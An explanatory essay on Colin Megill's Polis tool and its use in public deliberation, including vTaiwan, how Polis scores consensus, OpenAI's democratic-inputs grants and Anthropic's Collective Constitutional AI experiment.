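# Colin Megill's case for large-scale public deliberation on the rules for AI

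## Why Megill thinks elections and opinion polls are not enough

Colin Megill co-founded Polis, an open-source web tool for finding out what a large group of people thinks about a question, and the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains it. Participants write short statements in their own words and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. The software sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted and identifies statements that have support in every group. Taiwan's government has used Polis nationally, and the city of Amsterdam has also used it, according to a biography of Megill that mySociety, a civic technology charity, published for one of its conferences.

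More recently, Megill has turned to the question of who should decide how AI systems behave. Staff at OpenAI asked Megill for help with this question in May 2023, and a month later Megill published research on Polis and language models with staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Megill proposes that large groups of ordinary people should help set the values and rules of AI. The proposal rests on a view of democracy that Megill formed about a decade earlier, in response to protest movements.

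Megill, Barry and Small (2022), in *“Coherent Mode” for the World’s Public Square*, trace the design of Polis to the Green Revolution in Iran in 2009 and 2010 and to Occupy Wall Street in 2011. They write that Twitter had helped bring people onto the streets but was much worse at turning a crowd's many opinions into something like a law or a constitution. Development of Polis began in 2012. Mathias Wasik, who has overseen Polis projects for nearly a decade, writes in Vital City's *Mayor Mamdani, Here’s What Mass Engagement Looks Like in Practice* that Megill led a group of technologists in Seattle. He says they published the code in 2016 because Audrey Tang, who became Taiwan's digital minister that year, insisted on transparent tools for public deliberation.

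In deliberation, people consider one another's views before they form a collective judgment. Scholars disagree about whether voting on short statements qualifies. A decision has legitimacy when people have good reason to accept it as rightly made, even if they disagree with it. A candidate who concedes after losing a fair election is recognising the legitimacy of the result. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who study an issue, discuss it at length and make recommendations. Assemblies take a lot of organising. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* lists pay and childcare (so that attendance isn't limited to people who are already interested and have free time), briefing materials, access to experts, and facilitated discussion.

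### What a vote and a poll leave out

In TIME's *Inside OpenAI’s Plan to Make AI More ‘Democratic’* (2024), Billy Perrigo paraphrases Megill as saying that voters have views on schools, taxes, policing and much else but get one choice every few years, and that democracy has barely evolved in hundreds of years while the world has changed beyond recognition. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, with Megill as the last of five authors, give a longer version of this history in *Polis* (2021). They write that Athenian citizens deliberated every major issue themselves, that this could not work beyond the size of a city-state, and that representative government solved the problem of size by giving up much of the citizens' part in deliberation.

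Parties make the compression worse, on this account, because they bundle issues together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Implications for Democracy*, a short page with no named author, proposes separating them so that each issue gives a clearer signal. Wasik describes a pattern of opinion that no party platform would have captured, from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Most residents liked the idea of more locally sourced food, and they split over drag shows in public spaces, but Wasik could not infer a person's view of the drag shows from their view of the food.

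This is only one pair of issues, though, and Wasik chose it. Megill has described voting on Polis quite differently. In a recorded conversation with Tang and the writer Tom Atlee, which archive.tw (2018) published in full, he said that people vote "in incredibly deterministic patterns", so someone who agrees with one statement will almost certainly reject certain others. Opinion groups could hardly form without such patterns. But the more predictably opinions go together, the less a voter loses by choosing a bundle of positions, so the strength of this complaint depends on the issue and the place.

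The complaint about opinion polls is that the people who commission them choose the questions. The Computational Democracy Project claims that polls contain only questions whose answers those in power already know, are ready to hear, or can exploit because the subject is divisive. That is wrong as a general claim, because newspapers, universities and opposition parties also commission polls, and governments regularly dislike the results. It is still true that someone answering a fixed questionnaire cannot add a question the pollster forgot or react to what another respondent thinks.

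Megill does not think it is enough to let people write whatever they like, either. Participants also have to vote on one another's statements, because otherwise nobody can tell one person's complaint from a view that half the town shares. American federal agencies already invite written comments on draft rules, and Megill was scathing about the results in the 2018 conversation. Officials had described receiving a million comments on a proposal, with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff to read them for a limited period, no numbers to go by and no way of knowing who had written what. Meanwhile, Megill said, thirty industry lawyers sat in the room next door. Megill sided with the people who flooded the Federal Communications Commission with 500,000 fake comments, because the flood showed how bad the system was.

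Megill wants this combination to give the public control over the agenda. Megill and colleagues call agenda-setting "usually the least popularly controlled phase of a deliberative process", and the project's page lists moving that power to the population among its aims. Actual Polis conversations have only partly achieved this. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 of them, each with at least 100 participants. The convener, meaning the body that opens the conversation, frames the topic, writes the first statements, and decides whether new statements need approval before they appear and who hears about the exercise. Participants can add statements, but they had access to fewer than half of the statements in their conversations. The public therefore has more power over the questions than in a poll, but the convener keeps a large share of it.

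### How the methods compare

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), which Megill co-wrote with Anthropic staff, compares Polis with three other ways of consulting people. The table follows the paper's comparison where there is one. The row on elections and the entries on group size and the cost of a poll are additions.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Number of people | Depth |
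|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | High, but states pay it anyway | Once every few years | The whole electorate | One choice between candidates or parties |
| Opinion poll | Low beside an assembly | Fast | Often about a thousand, sampled to represent many more | Fixed questions; easy to count, little nuance |
| Focus group | High | Faster than an assembly | A handful; does not scale | Robust summaries of what people think |
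| Citizens' assembly | Very high | Slow | Usually dozens to a few hundred | Intensive deliberation |
| Polis | Lower than a focus group or an assembly | Faster than either | From a hundred to tens of thousands | "A kind of rough ethnography" |

Small and colleagues concede that Polis gives up some robustness in exchange for a poll's speed and inclusiveness. They neither define nor measure robustness, and they are judging a product they developed. They presumably mean that members of an assembly hear evidence and have to answer each other's arguments over days or weeks, while a Polis participant can vote on ten statements on a phone and leave.

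Polis also takes more work to run than the software suggests. The same paper estimates that a successful conversation takes dozens of hours of expert analysis, plus the work of writing opening statements and moderating new ones. It also warns that this work can silence voices or bias the result.

About 2,000 of Bowling Green's 65,000 residents took part in the city's first Polis conversation, in 2018. The 2023 paper presents this 3 per cent participation rate as remarkably high for a deliberative exercise, where 0.1 to 0.3 per cent would be typical for a town of that size. The rate is impressive, but it does not make the result more representative than a decent poll of 500 people, because the participants selected themselves.

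Megill described another limit of Polis to Atlee in 2018. Polis is good at showing the full range of opinion, Megill said, but tools that make people choose between pairs of options are better at finding a single best answer. "We're weak if the desire is a discrete outcome." Lawmaking needs discrete outcomes, so Polis depends on another process to turn its results into a decision. The best-known process of this kind is Taiwan's.

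### vTaiwan

In December 2014, a few months after the student-led protests known as the Sunflower Movement, the minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a hackathon held by g0v, a Taiwanese community of civic-minded programmers. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies, she asked for volunteers to build a platform on which the whole nation could discuss policy. The volunteers built vTaiwan, which is meant to help policymakers reach decisions that gain legitimacy through consultation, according to MIT Technology Review. The process included Polis and face-to-face meetings, and defining the problem alone could take from a few weeks to a year.

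Small and colleagues described vTaiwan in 2021 as the most consequential use of Polis in government. In the best-known case, supporters and opponents of Uber came to agree that it and the taxi firms should compete on equal terms, and the government wrote new regulations informed by that consensus, Democracy Technologies reports. In another case, Wasik writes, officials had tried for years to legalise online alcohol sales while merchants, e-commerce platforms and people worried about underage drinking blocked one another. Some 450 participants reached a consensus through vTaiwan within weeks, and the government acted on their recommendations.

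Wasik reports that vTaiwan addressed more than 28 issues between 2016 and 2024, and that 80 per cent of them led to government action. These figures should be treated with caution. Wasik works on Polis deployments, and the article urges New York's mayor to adopt the tool. It doesn't list the issues or define "government action", which could cover anything from a statute to a change in guidance. Even where the government did act, vTaiwan may have preceded the decision without influencing it.

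Outside assessments are more mixed. Beth Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, credits the process with enabling more than 200,000 people to help craft 26 national laws. For comparison, Noveck notes that only one of the 28,000 proposals that Madrid residents submitted on their city's platform became policy. But the 200,000 may overstate participation, since People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* gives the same number for vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020. The 26 laws also don't match 80 per cent of 28 issues, which would be about 22, probably because the two writers are counting different things.

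Noveck's main point is that vTaiwan has declined. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped to create vTaiwan, told the Daily Beast that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018. Hsu said the government has no duty to adopt the recommendations, so "legislators don't take it seriously". Democracy Technologies quotes a policymaker who called it "a tiger without teeth", but maintains that vTaiwan did shape rules on e-scooters, financial technology and other parts of the digital economy. Wasik's tally of successes covers a period ending in 2024, but if Hsu is right, most of them must date from the first two or three years of that period.

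By 2025 vTaiwan had become a volunteer project without direct government support. People Powered reports five to seven active contributors and about 50 participants per event. The organisers have no figures on how many policies the project has influenced, but they say the National Human Rights Commission included some of their feedback in its recommendations on Taiwan's draft AI law. Small and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Polis had also become part of Join, a successor government platform to which half of Taiwan's citizens subscribed.

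Taiwan's early cases are good evidence that a process built around Polis can feed into law when ministers want it to. They are much weaker evidence that the method has authority of its own, because most of its influence disappeared when officials lost interest.

### From a map of opinion to legitimacy

Megill claims something like authority for the results. Megill's clearest statement of this comes from the 2018 conversation, in a passage that archive.tw's *Colin Megill* page attributes by name. Megill said that civil society has room to compromise if officials are willing to run a conversation. If they aren't, independent media and universities can run it themselves and "feed that into a situation where it creates legitimacy". Megill called this more art than science.

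The 2022 paper, with Megill as first author, makes bolder claims. It proposes that Twitter extend Birdwatch, its system for letting users add context to misleading posts, into a tool for mapping public opinion on any subject. Megill and his colleagues write that balancing participants demographically and favouring ideas with support across opinion groups helps people agree and makes the outcome legitimate. They argue that officials "cannot refuse these results" because anyone can look them up. They also say that journalists can keep the subject in the news, and that all this together yields "a formidable mandate".

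This argument conflates pressure with legitimacy. Public results can put useful pressure on officials, but that pressure does not make a decision legitimate. Legitimacy depends on who took part, on what terms, and whether those who lost had a fair hearing. Megill and colleagues partly address this by proposing a random sample of residents as a "base layer", with separate layers for experts, people directly affected by the issue, and officials. A journalist could then report what the random sample agreed on and how the mayor responded. The design is sensible, but much of the legitimacy would come from the sampling, as it does in a citizens' assembly, and an ordinary open Polis conversation has no such sample.

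vTaiwan's results were public, but that did not put enough pressure on legislators, who ignored them. Bowling Green had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In 2018 Megill counted the town's first conversation a success because it had revealed wide agreement on local matters across party lines, but he added that it had not "moved the dial on any specific issue". Five years later, the joint paper with Anthropic staff said more favourably that residents had found consensus and had been able to hold their officials accountable for acting on it. The paper names no action that followed, so Megill's earlier, more modest account is more credible.

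A deeper objection is that even a perfect map of opinion would be the wrong basis for democracy. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes this case against researchers who hope to improve democracy with random selection, deliberation and AI. It criticizes citizens' assemblies more than Polis. The essay argues that people form their views as members of churches, unions, parties and movements, rather than arriving with finished opinions that someone can collect. These groups compete for power over many years, and losers accept defeat because their group survives and may win next time. On this view, an assembly that dissolves after a few weekends cannot give them that assurance, and it cannot bargain or hold anyone to a promise.

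The essay's best example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota of churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers, rural organisers and Black barbershops. It helped win a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-vote majority in the state senate. The coalition had nearly split the year before, when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Progressive Christians were furious, while the Muslim members, the barbershops and part of the rural base approved. The coalition stayed together because its leaders had spent years meeting, arguing and learning what they owed one another.

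Polis could have mapped that disagreement in an afternoon and shown that everyone still wanted better childcare. But the members of a Polis opinion group may never have met, and the group has no leader who could offer a concession on its behalf. The complaint about party platforms also leaves out a benefit of bundling issues. Bundling is how people who disagree about abortion come to fight for childcare together, with each side giving something up. When a tool treats every issue separately, somebody else has to do that bargaining.

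Megill has no known reply to this essay, but the 2022 paper contains the material for a fairly good one. Megill and colleagues do not propose to replace parties or parliaments. They describe the map as an input to later processes, want officials to take part in a formal role, and count on journalists to hold the powerful to the results. The essay allows for nearly as much, since it accepts that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition and that AI might help an organised group find common purpose. On that modest reading the two positions are compatible, but the claim that officials "cannot refuse" must be dropped.

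Megill seems to have partly recognized this in 2018. Megill told Atlee that ministries in several countries were by then running Polis conversations, which often drew no more than a couple of hundred people. Taiwan was different because vTaiwan had come out of g0v, a movement with members, a history and a public following, which Megill said "matters a lot".

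## How Polis finds agreement, and whether that is deliberation

vTaiwan's 2015 conversation about Uber is a good example of how Polis works, because Small and colleagues published its figures alongside the formulas in their 2021 paper. Close to 2,000 people took part. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, posted on social media, and bought Facebook advertisements to get a mix of locations and genders. They stopped recruiting once they thought they had enough people to gauge public sentiment.

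### From the prompt to the votes

The organiser first writes a prompt, a short description of the feedback they want. A narrow question, such as whether to move a meeting, leaves participants with little to write about. A question like "Should we ban all guns?" pushes them towards an answer. Small and colleagues recommend an open question, such as "What problems are you facing?", provided participants share a context, such as working for the same company. The organiser can then add seed statements, which set the tone and give the first participants something to vote on.

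Participants vote on one statement at a time. They can write a new statement of fewer than 140 characters if their own view is missing, but they can't reply to anyone else's. A new statement can go out immediately unless the organiser requires approval first, and moderators may remove it later.

In the Uber conversation, 100 people wrote nearly 200 statements, and moderators kept 98. They removed statements that were unclear or irrelevant, or that repeated a sentiment already expressed. Spotting repetition takes judgment, because statements that look like duplicates, such as "Uber should pay tax" and "Uber should pay the same tax as taxi firms", could divide people differently. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators". They now advise lighter moderation, because the software can now select which statements to show.

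This choice, called routing, matters because in a large conversation hardly anyone votes on everything. Polis picks the next statement at random, but gives some statements better odds than others:

Priority = [A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

A is the estimated share of voters who agree with the statement. P is the share who pass, often because the statement is unclear or off topic, though the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* page notes that technical language may also lead people to pass. E is high for statements that separate people on the map of opinion described below. N is the number of votes so far. The last factor favors new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 2 after 15 votes, and then approaches 1.

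The factor A works against small minorities because it measures agreement among all participants. Suppose 20 per cent agree with one statement, 80 per cent agree with another, and the other factors are equal. After squaring, the first is one-sixteenth as likely to appear as the second. If the statement divides people sharply, a high E can offset this. Small and colleagues call the current approach "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic".

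### From votes to opinion groups

Polis puts the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. The software doesn't analyse the words in the statements, so it worked in Chinese without changes.

Most of the table is usually empty. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ*, the largest conversation took place in Germany, where more than 33,000 people cast nearly two million votes on 1,000 statements. That is about 60 votes each, which leaves roughly 94 per cent of the table blank. Polis fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. It also drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, since they would otherwise cluster in the middle of the map. This left 1,238 participants in the Uber conversation, less than two thirds of those who took part.

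With 98 statements, each participant's votes are a point in a space of 98 dimensions, too many to draw. Principal component analysis reduces these to two. It finds the combination of statements on which participants differ most, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. These two combinations become the axes of a map on which people who voted alike are close together.

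In the Uber conversation, the first axis ran from supporters of Uber to opponents and captured 22 per cent of the variation in votes. The second, which mostly reflected attitudes to regulation, captured 6.2 per cent. The map therefore left out more than 70 per cent of the variation. Some of this was presumably noise, but some must have been real disagreement about smaller issues.

People who voted on few statements still end up too close to the centre, because averages fill so much of their row. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's position by the square root of C/Cₚ, where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements therefore ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction. Small and colleagues disclosed a bug that weakened this correction in heavily moderated conversations.

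Polis then sorts people into opinion groups with a method called k-means. It places a given number of centre points on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its participants, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that makes the groups most compact and best separated. Because it never tries one group, it will report at least two even if opinion shades gradually from one extreme to the other, so readers need to check how far apart the groups are.

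Finally, Polis produces a report listing the statements that best distinguish each group from everyone else. Opponents of Uber worried about safety and unfair competition with taxis, while supporters preferred its service and thought its drivers were safer. The report also lists statements with support on both sides, such as that UberX drivers should have liability insurance for their passengers. Wording made a big difference. Opponents of Uber tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi services could improve, so a pollster who asked only about manners would have missed the agreement.

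### The consensus score

To rank statements by how widely the groups share them, Polis uses a score called group-informed consensus. For each opinion group, it takes the number of members who agreed (A) and the number who voted (V), adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second, and divides. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

Score = (1 + A₁)/(2 + V₁) × (1 + A₂)/(2 + V₂) × …

Adding the 1 and 2 gives a group that hasn't voted on a statement a value of one half and prevents division by zero. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

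Suppose a conversation has one group of 80 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 2 | 82% | 81/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| Y | 60 | 15 | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 ≈ 0.54 |

X wins a simple count, but Y's score is four times as high. In an ordinary vote, the 20 lose whenever the 80 agree. Under this scoring, even one small group can keep a statement from scoring high if its members unite against it, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* page.

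However, this works only if the software recognises the 20 as a group. Suppose participants divide mainly over another issue, and the software puts ten of the 20 in each of two groups of 50. X now gets 41 agreements in each group, while Y gets 37 in one and 38 in the other. X scores 0.65 and Y 0.55, so the majority's favourite ranks higher again, although nobody has changed a vote. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score "can vary significantly" with the choice of groups. Many real minorities are scattered like this. Wheelchair users, for example, may agree about broken pavements and disagree about everything else, so Polis is unlikely to give them their own group.

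The score also counts a mild preference as much as a desperate need, although Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark statements as important to them. And it protects any united minority, whether or not its cause is just. If the 20 owned valuable taxi licences, they could keep a popular reform off the top of the list.

Scores from different conversations aren't directly comparable either. A statement with 75 per cent support in every group scores about 0.56 if there are two groups and 0.24 if there are five.

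### "Coherent Mode" and the problem of who takes part

People who choose to join a Polis conversation are unlikely to be typical of the public. The consensus score partly reduces this problem because it depends on the share of each group that agrees. If twice as many Uber supporters join and vote in the same proportions, the score barely changes as long as the groups stay the same. But the score can't account for the views of people who don't take part.

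Megill and colleagues suggested a remedy in "Coherent Mode", their November 2022 proposal for extending Twitter's Birdwatch. Birdwatch highlighted the notes that people with different political views rated as helpful. Elon Musk had bought Twitter a few weeks earlier, and the paper opens by quoting his description of Twitter as a digital town square.

Polis and Birdwatch are examples of bridging-based ranking, a term from the researcher Aviv Ovadya for methods that promote what people on different sides approve of. Polis divides people into groups and multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, while Birdwatch places users on a continuous scale and identifies approval that their positions don't explain. Megill and colleagues argued that every Birdwatch discussion had the same implicit prompt, "is this tweet accurate?", and that Twitter could use the same system for other questions.

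A burst of local activity on a topic might start the process, or an official might ask what the public thinks and promise to receive the results. A language model could also be used to identify topics, and randomly chosen users would vote on whether to go ahead. Participants would then write statements, either as Birdwatch notes or as replies to a tweet, and vote on them. Alternatively, the software would collect existing tweets on a trending topic. Megill and colleagues considered this the least safe option because it would automate moderation and the choice of prompt and seed statements. After a fixed period, Twitter would publish the results and could send them to the relevant officials.

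To counter self-selection, the demographically balanced random sample would vote alongside anyone else who wanted to join, and analysts could then separate the two sets of votes. Members of the sample could also invite some of the experts and officials. Combining open participation with a sample makes sense, since the first brings in ideas and the second shows how widely people share them. But if Twitter recruits only its own users, it misses everyone else in the city. People interested in politics are also more likely to accept an invitation, and balancing the sample by age or gender doesn't correct for that.

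In 2020 Demos, a British think tank, used Polis with a sample representative of the whole country. Demos described this as the first nationally representative use of the tool, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *DEMOS pairs Polis with nationwide representative sampling*. The project's *Millions of Participants* page calls the benefit of millions taking part "dubious", because a random sample of 2,000 to 10,000 people gives robust data. If so, the case for inviting everyone has to rest on the new ideas people bring, or on the value of giving everyone a chance to speak, rather than on measuring opinion more accurately.

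Megill and colleagues also claim that bridging makes fake accounts less effective. Accounts that keep voting together move to the same part of the map, so their votes stop looking like support from different sides. This works well against people who want to promote a statement, but less well against people who want to block one. In Polis, a few dozen coordinated accounts that formed their own opinion group would have the same blocking power as the 20 people in the example. The proposal's other safeguards, such as verified phone numbers and a separate random sample, would matter more against blocking.

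### Is voting on statements deliberation?

The people behind Polis describe it in different ways. Small and colleagues, including Megill, gave their 2021 paper the subtitle "Scaling Deliberation by Mapping High Dimensional Opinion Spaces". The Computational Democracy Project, however, calls Polis a technology for "survey research" on its page about the tool. Liz Barry, the project's head of partnerships, distinguishes "listening at scale" from "in-person deliberation" in her guide, *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*. The project also concedes in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that observers have "reasonably asked" whether Polis surveys a population or develops consensus.

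The case against calling Polis deliberation is that deliberation usually involves giving reasons and answering other people's. A taxi driver on Polis can vote against a statement but can't tell its author why, and the author can't respond. The 140-character limit on statements leaves little room for reasons, and most participants never write a statement. The Computational Democracy Project reports about ten voters for every writer across its conversations, and the Uber conversation had about twenty participants for every writer.

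Megill answered a version of this objection at a 2022 conference at Bard College, when the journalist Steven Mazie asked whether Polis is really a conversation if nobody responds in words. *Computing consensus* (Connor 2026), an article by a linguistic anthropologist, includes a transcript. Megill said that most people on social media read without writing, so a few people produce most of the content. He called writing "a high-tax activity" because you have to summarise what came before and add a new thought. Polis makes voting the main activity so that everyone present can take part.

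In a 2016 blog post, Megill gave a more technical reason: "Doing away with replies gets you something very special. It gets you a matrix." Megill wrote that machines are very good at analysing a matrix and humans aren't. Small and colleagues add that it is harder to drag a conversation off topic without threads.

Megill's two explanations are compatible, though Connor treats them as different justifications for different audiences, because a vote is both easy to cast and easy to count. Neither explanation shows that voting can substitute for discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin has argued that it is hard to combine equality, mass participation and careful deliberation, and Megill's answer defends mass participation.

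Connor's main objection concerns the word "consensus". Connor argues that people traditionally reach consensus by talking, whereas the developers of Polis treat it as a pattern that already exists in people's opinions and that software can find. Christopher Small, who co-founded the project with Megill, told an audience of programmers in 2018 that there are shared ideas underneath the "political manoeuvrings" and horse trading. Connor replies that conflict is an essential part of democracy and shouldn't be filtered out.

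The article's central example is Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. The association stopped using Polis after one experiment, partly because of data protection concerns. De la Rive Box told Connor that Polis had found consensus among substantively unrelated statements, and that real consensus requires people to talk in person.

This evidence is limited, because Connor found no other public criticism like de la Rive Box's and relied mainly on published talks, papers and media coverage. Nobody from the project responded to Connor. Connor describes consensus statements as the ones with the most agreement within each group, but statements score higher for agreement across groups. Connor also overstates how thoroughly Polis filters out conflict, since its reports show what divides the groups as well as what they share.

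Still, de la Rive Box had noticed a real problem: a list of popular statements is not a common position. Three statements can each be supported by 70 per cent of participants while only 10 per cent support all three, because a different majority backs each one. People may also agree with both cheaper fares and higher pay for drivers without having to choose between them.

Polis might still change people's minds. Organisers can let participants see the map while they vote, and Small and colleagues hypothesised that showing people their common ground would help break political deadlocks. But they wrote in 2021 that no study had examined how the different displays affect behaviour. They also did not report what participants in the Uber conversation thought beforehand, so nobody can tell from their figures whether the conversation created agreement or revealed agreement that already existed.

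Polis counts as deliberation if that only means considering other people's views, since people have to read a statement to vote on it sensibly, but not if it requires an exchange of reasons. It is more accurate to call it a survey that respondents help to write, and it can be a useful first stage of deliberation. The Computational Democracy Project suggests using it this way in citizens' assemblies, to hear from the wider public before the members deliberate in small groups. vTaiwan similarly held its face-to-face meetings after the online stage.

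## What happened when AI developers and governments asked the public

In early May 2023, seven OpenAI staff met Megill at the company's San Francisco headquarters. According to Perrigo's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, one of them, the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wanted Megill's help. Perrigo describes Megill as advising the company on how deliberative technology could help the public agree on rules for AI. This reporter's summary doesn't establish what Megill recommended or whether OpenAI followed the advice. Three weeks after the meeting, OpenAI announced a grant programme. It thanked Megill in the announcement and again when it reported the results, each time in a list of more than twenty people.

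### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI's non-profit arm announced ten grants of $100,000 in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and then transparently decides on an outcome. It named Polis as one of nine inspirations, but an ordinary Polis conversation doesn't meet this definition because participants select themselves, can't reply to one another, and don't make a final decision.

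Teams could use OpenAI's questions, such as when an assistant should give medical or legal advice and how far it should adapt to a user's tastes, or write their own. The programme covered only the behaviour of models, so that OpenAI could compare a model that followed a recommendation with one that didn't. Each team had about 14 weeks to build a prototype, test it on at least 500 people and publish a report. OpenAI cared more about improving the methods than about the answers, and the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

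Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for OpenAI's grants. The programme for OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023) demonstration day, where grant recipients presented their work, lists vTaiwan members among the speakers. OpenAI reported in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) that many teams saw public opinion change from one day to the next. Such changes complicate any plan to train a model on a single consultation. Some teams also found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. A team in the Philippines had trouble transcribing its focus groups because speech recognition worked badly in Tagalog and other local languages.

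The Collective Dialogues team looked for policies with support across political divides, much as Polis does. All its American guidelines, including one on vaccine information, had the support of more than 72 per cent of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. Each session still contained a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant answering certain questions under any circumstances, and a majority vote overrode them. (The Colin on this team is Colin Irwin, not Colin Megill.)

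In January 2024 OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, gave several reasons for this work in the talk *Collective Alignment* (2024). Lee said that nobody should trust a small group to make the best choices for everyone else. Lee also said public input could keep legislators from taking harsher action in response to the models and help OpenAI sell to customers in other countries.

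The clearest later result came in August 2025, when OpenAI published a comparison of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. OpenAI changed some passages where the two differed, but its staff decided which changes to accept. It is unclear whether the Collective Alignment team still existed under that name in 2026.

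Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described a different approach to Perrigo in November 2023: "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences." Perrigo published the remark in a newsletter also called *Inside OpenAI’s Plan to Make AI More ‘Democratic’*. Altman's approach would be a very detailed opinion poll, in which nobody would have to consider what anyone else thought.

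### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on the results of a public consultation. Its method, Constitutional AI, uses a written set of principles called a constitution. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and a second model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices train a preference model, which rewards the first model for similar responses. Anthropic's staff had written Claude's principles themselves, borrowing from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

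For the experiment, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic explained that it chose Polis partly because both organisations had already worked with the Polis team. Until shortly before the launch, some staff had preferred All Our Ideas, a rival tool. Anthropic thanked Megill and more than a dozen others for "support and guidance". Megill is not an author of the study and has no known published comment on its design or results.

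A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but had no means of matching them by race. Participants in unfiltered pilots had submitted nonsense, so staff admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) defend this filter in *Collective Constitutional AI* by pointing out that 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required more than having heard of or used ChatGPT, so the sample represents Americans who were already following the subject, and their views may differ from everyone else's.

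The prompt was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Staff wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project's moderators removed about three quarters of the statements, which left 275. Many of those removed were duplicates or gibberish. Others didn't suit the training method, such as a demand that AI report illegal activity, which the model couldn't do. The moderators also removed a proposal to restrict access to AI for people with criminal records. It may have been a bad proposal, but it raised a legitimate public question about who gets to use AI, which a chatbot's constitution couldn't address.

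Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, a score that rewards agreement in every group. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then worked down the ranking until they had 95 from the public. The lowest-ranked statement they included scored 0.723, which corresponds to about 85 per cent agreement in each group. Matching the number of ideas made the comparison fairer and reduced the risk that training would fail. It also meant that the number of ideas in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

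Three people then merged similar statements, and staff reworded them as instructions to the model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic was unsure about the merging because an idea that many people had submitted separately got no more weight than any other.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and preferred describing good behaviour to prohibiting bad behaviour. A statement that put the common good above individual rights failed for lack of consensus, as did one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Selecting for consensus produced principles that few people oppose, but left out a conflict on which a model might most need guidance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they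 left trade-offs between principles to the model.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. For the last two rows of the table, human raters compared pairs of models in conversation. Higher scores are better, and Claude Instant 1.2, an existing model, scores zero.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
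| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Anthropic reported no significant difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Huang and colleagues later described the gap in harmlessness as barely statistically significant, in favour of the model trained on the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The 22-point gap is small and means that raters would prefer that model about 53 per cent of the time.

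The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a social bias test, including age, religion and nationality. The test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The public model improved especially on disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, but Anthropic called the overall difference small.

The public model's answers matched American opinion surveys less closely than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused more often to give political opinions, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality. It was more willing to answer factual questions. For example, it explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

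None of these tests measures how closely a model follows its constitution. Anthropic also thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, because few of those prompts may have been relevant to some of the public's principles. The experiment shows that a developer can train a competent model on principles from the public. It is much weaker evidence that the participants got the behaviour they asked for, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the result.

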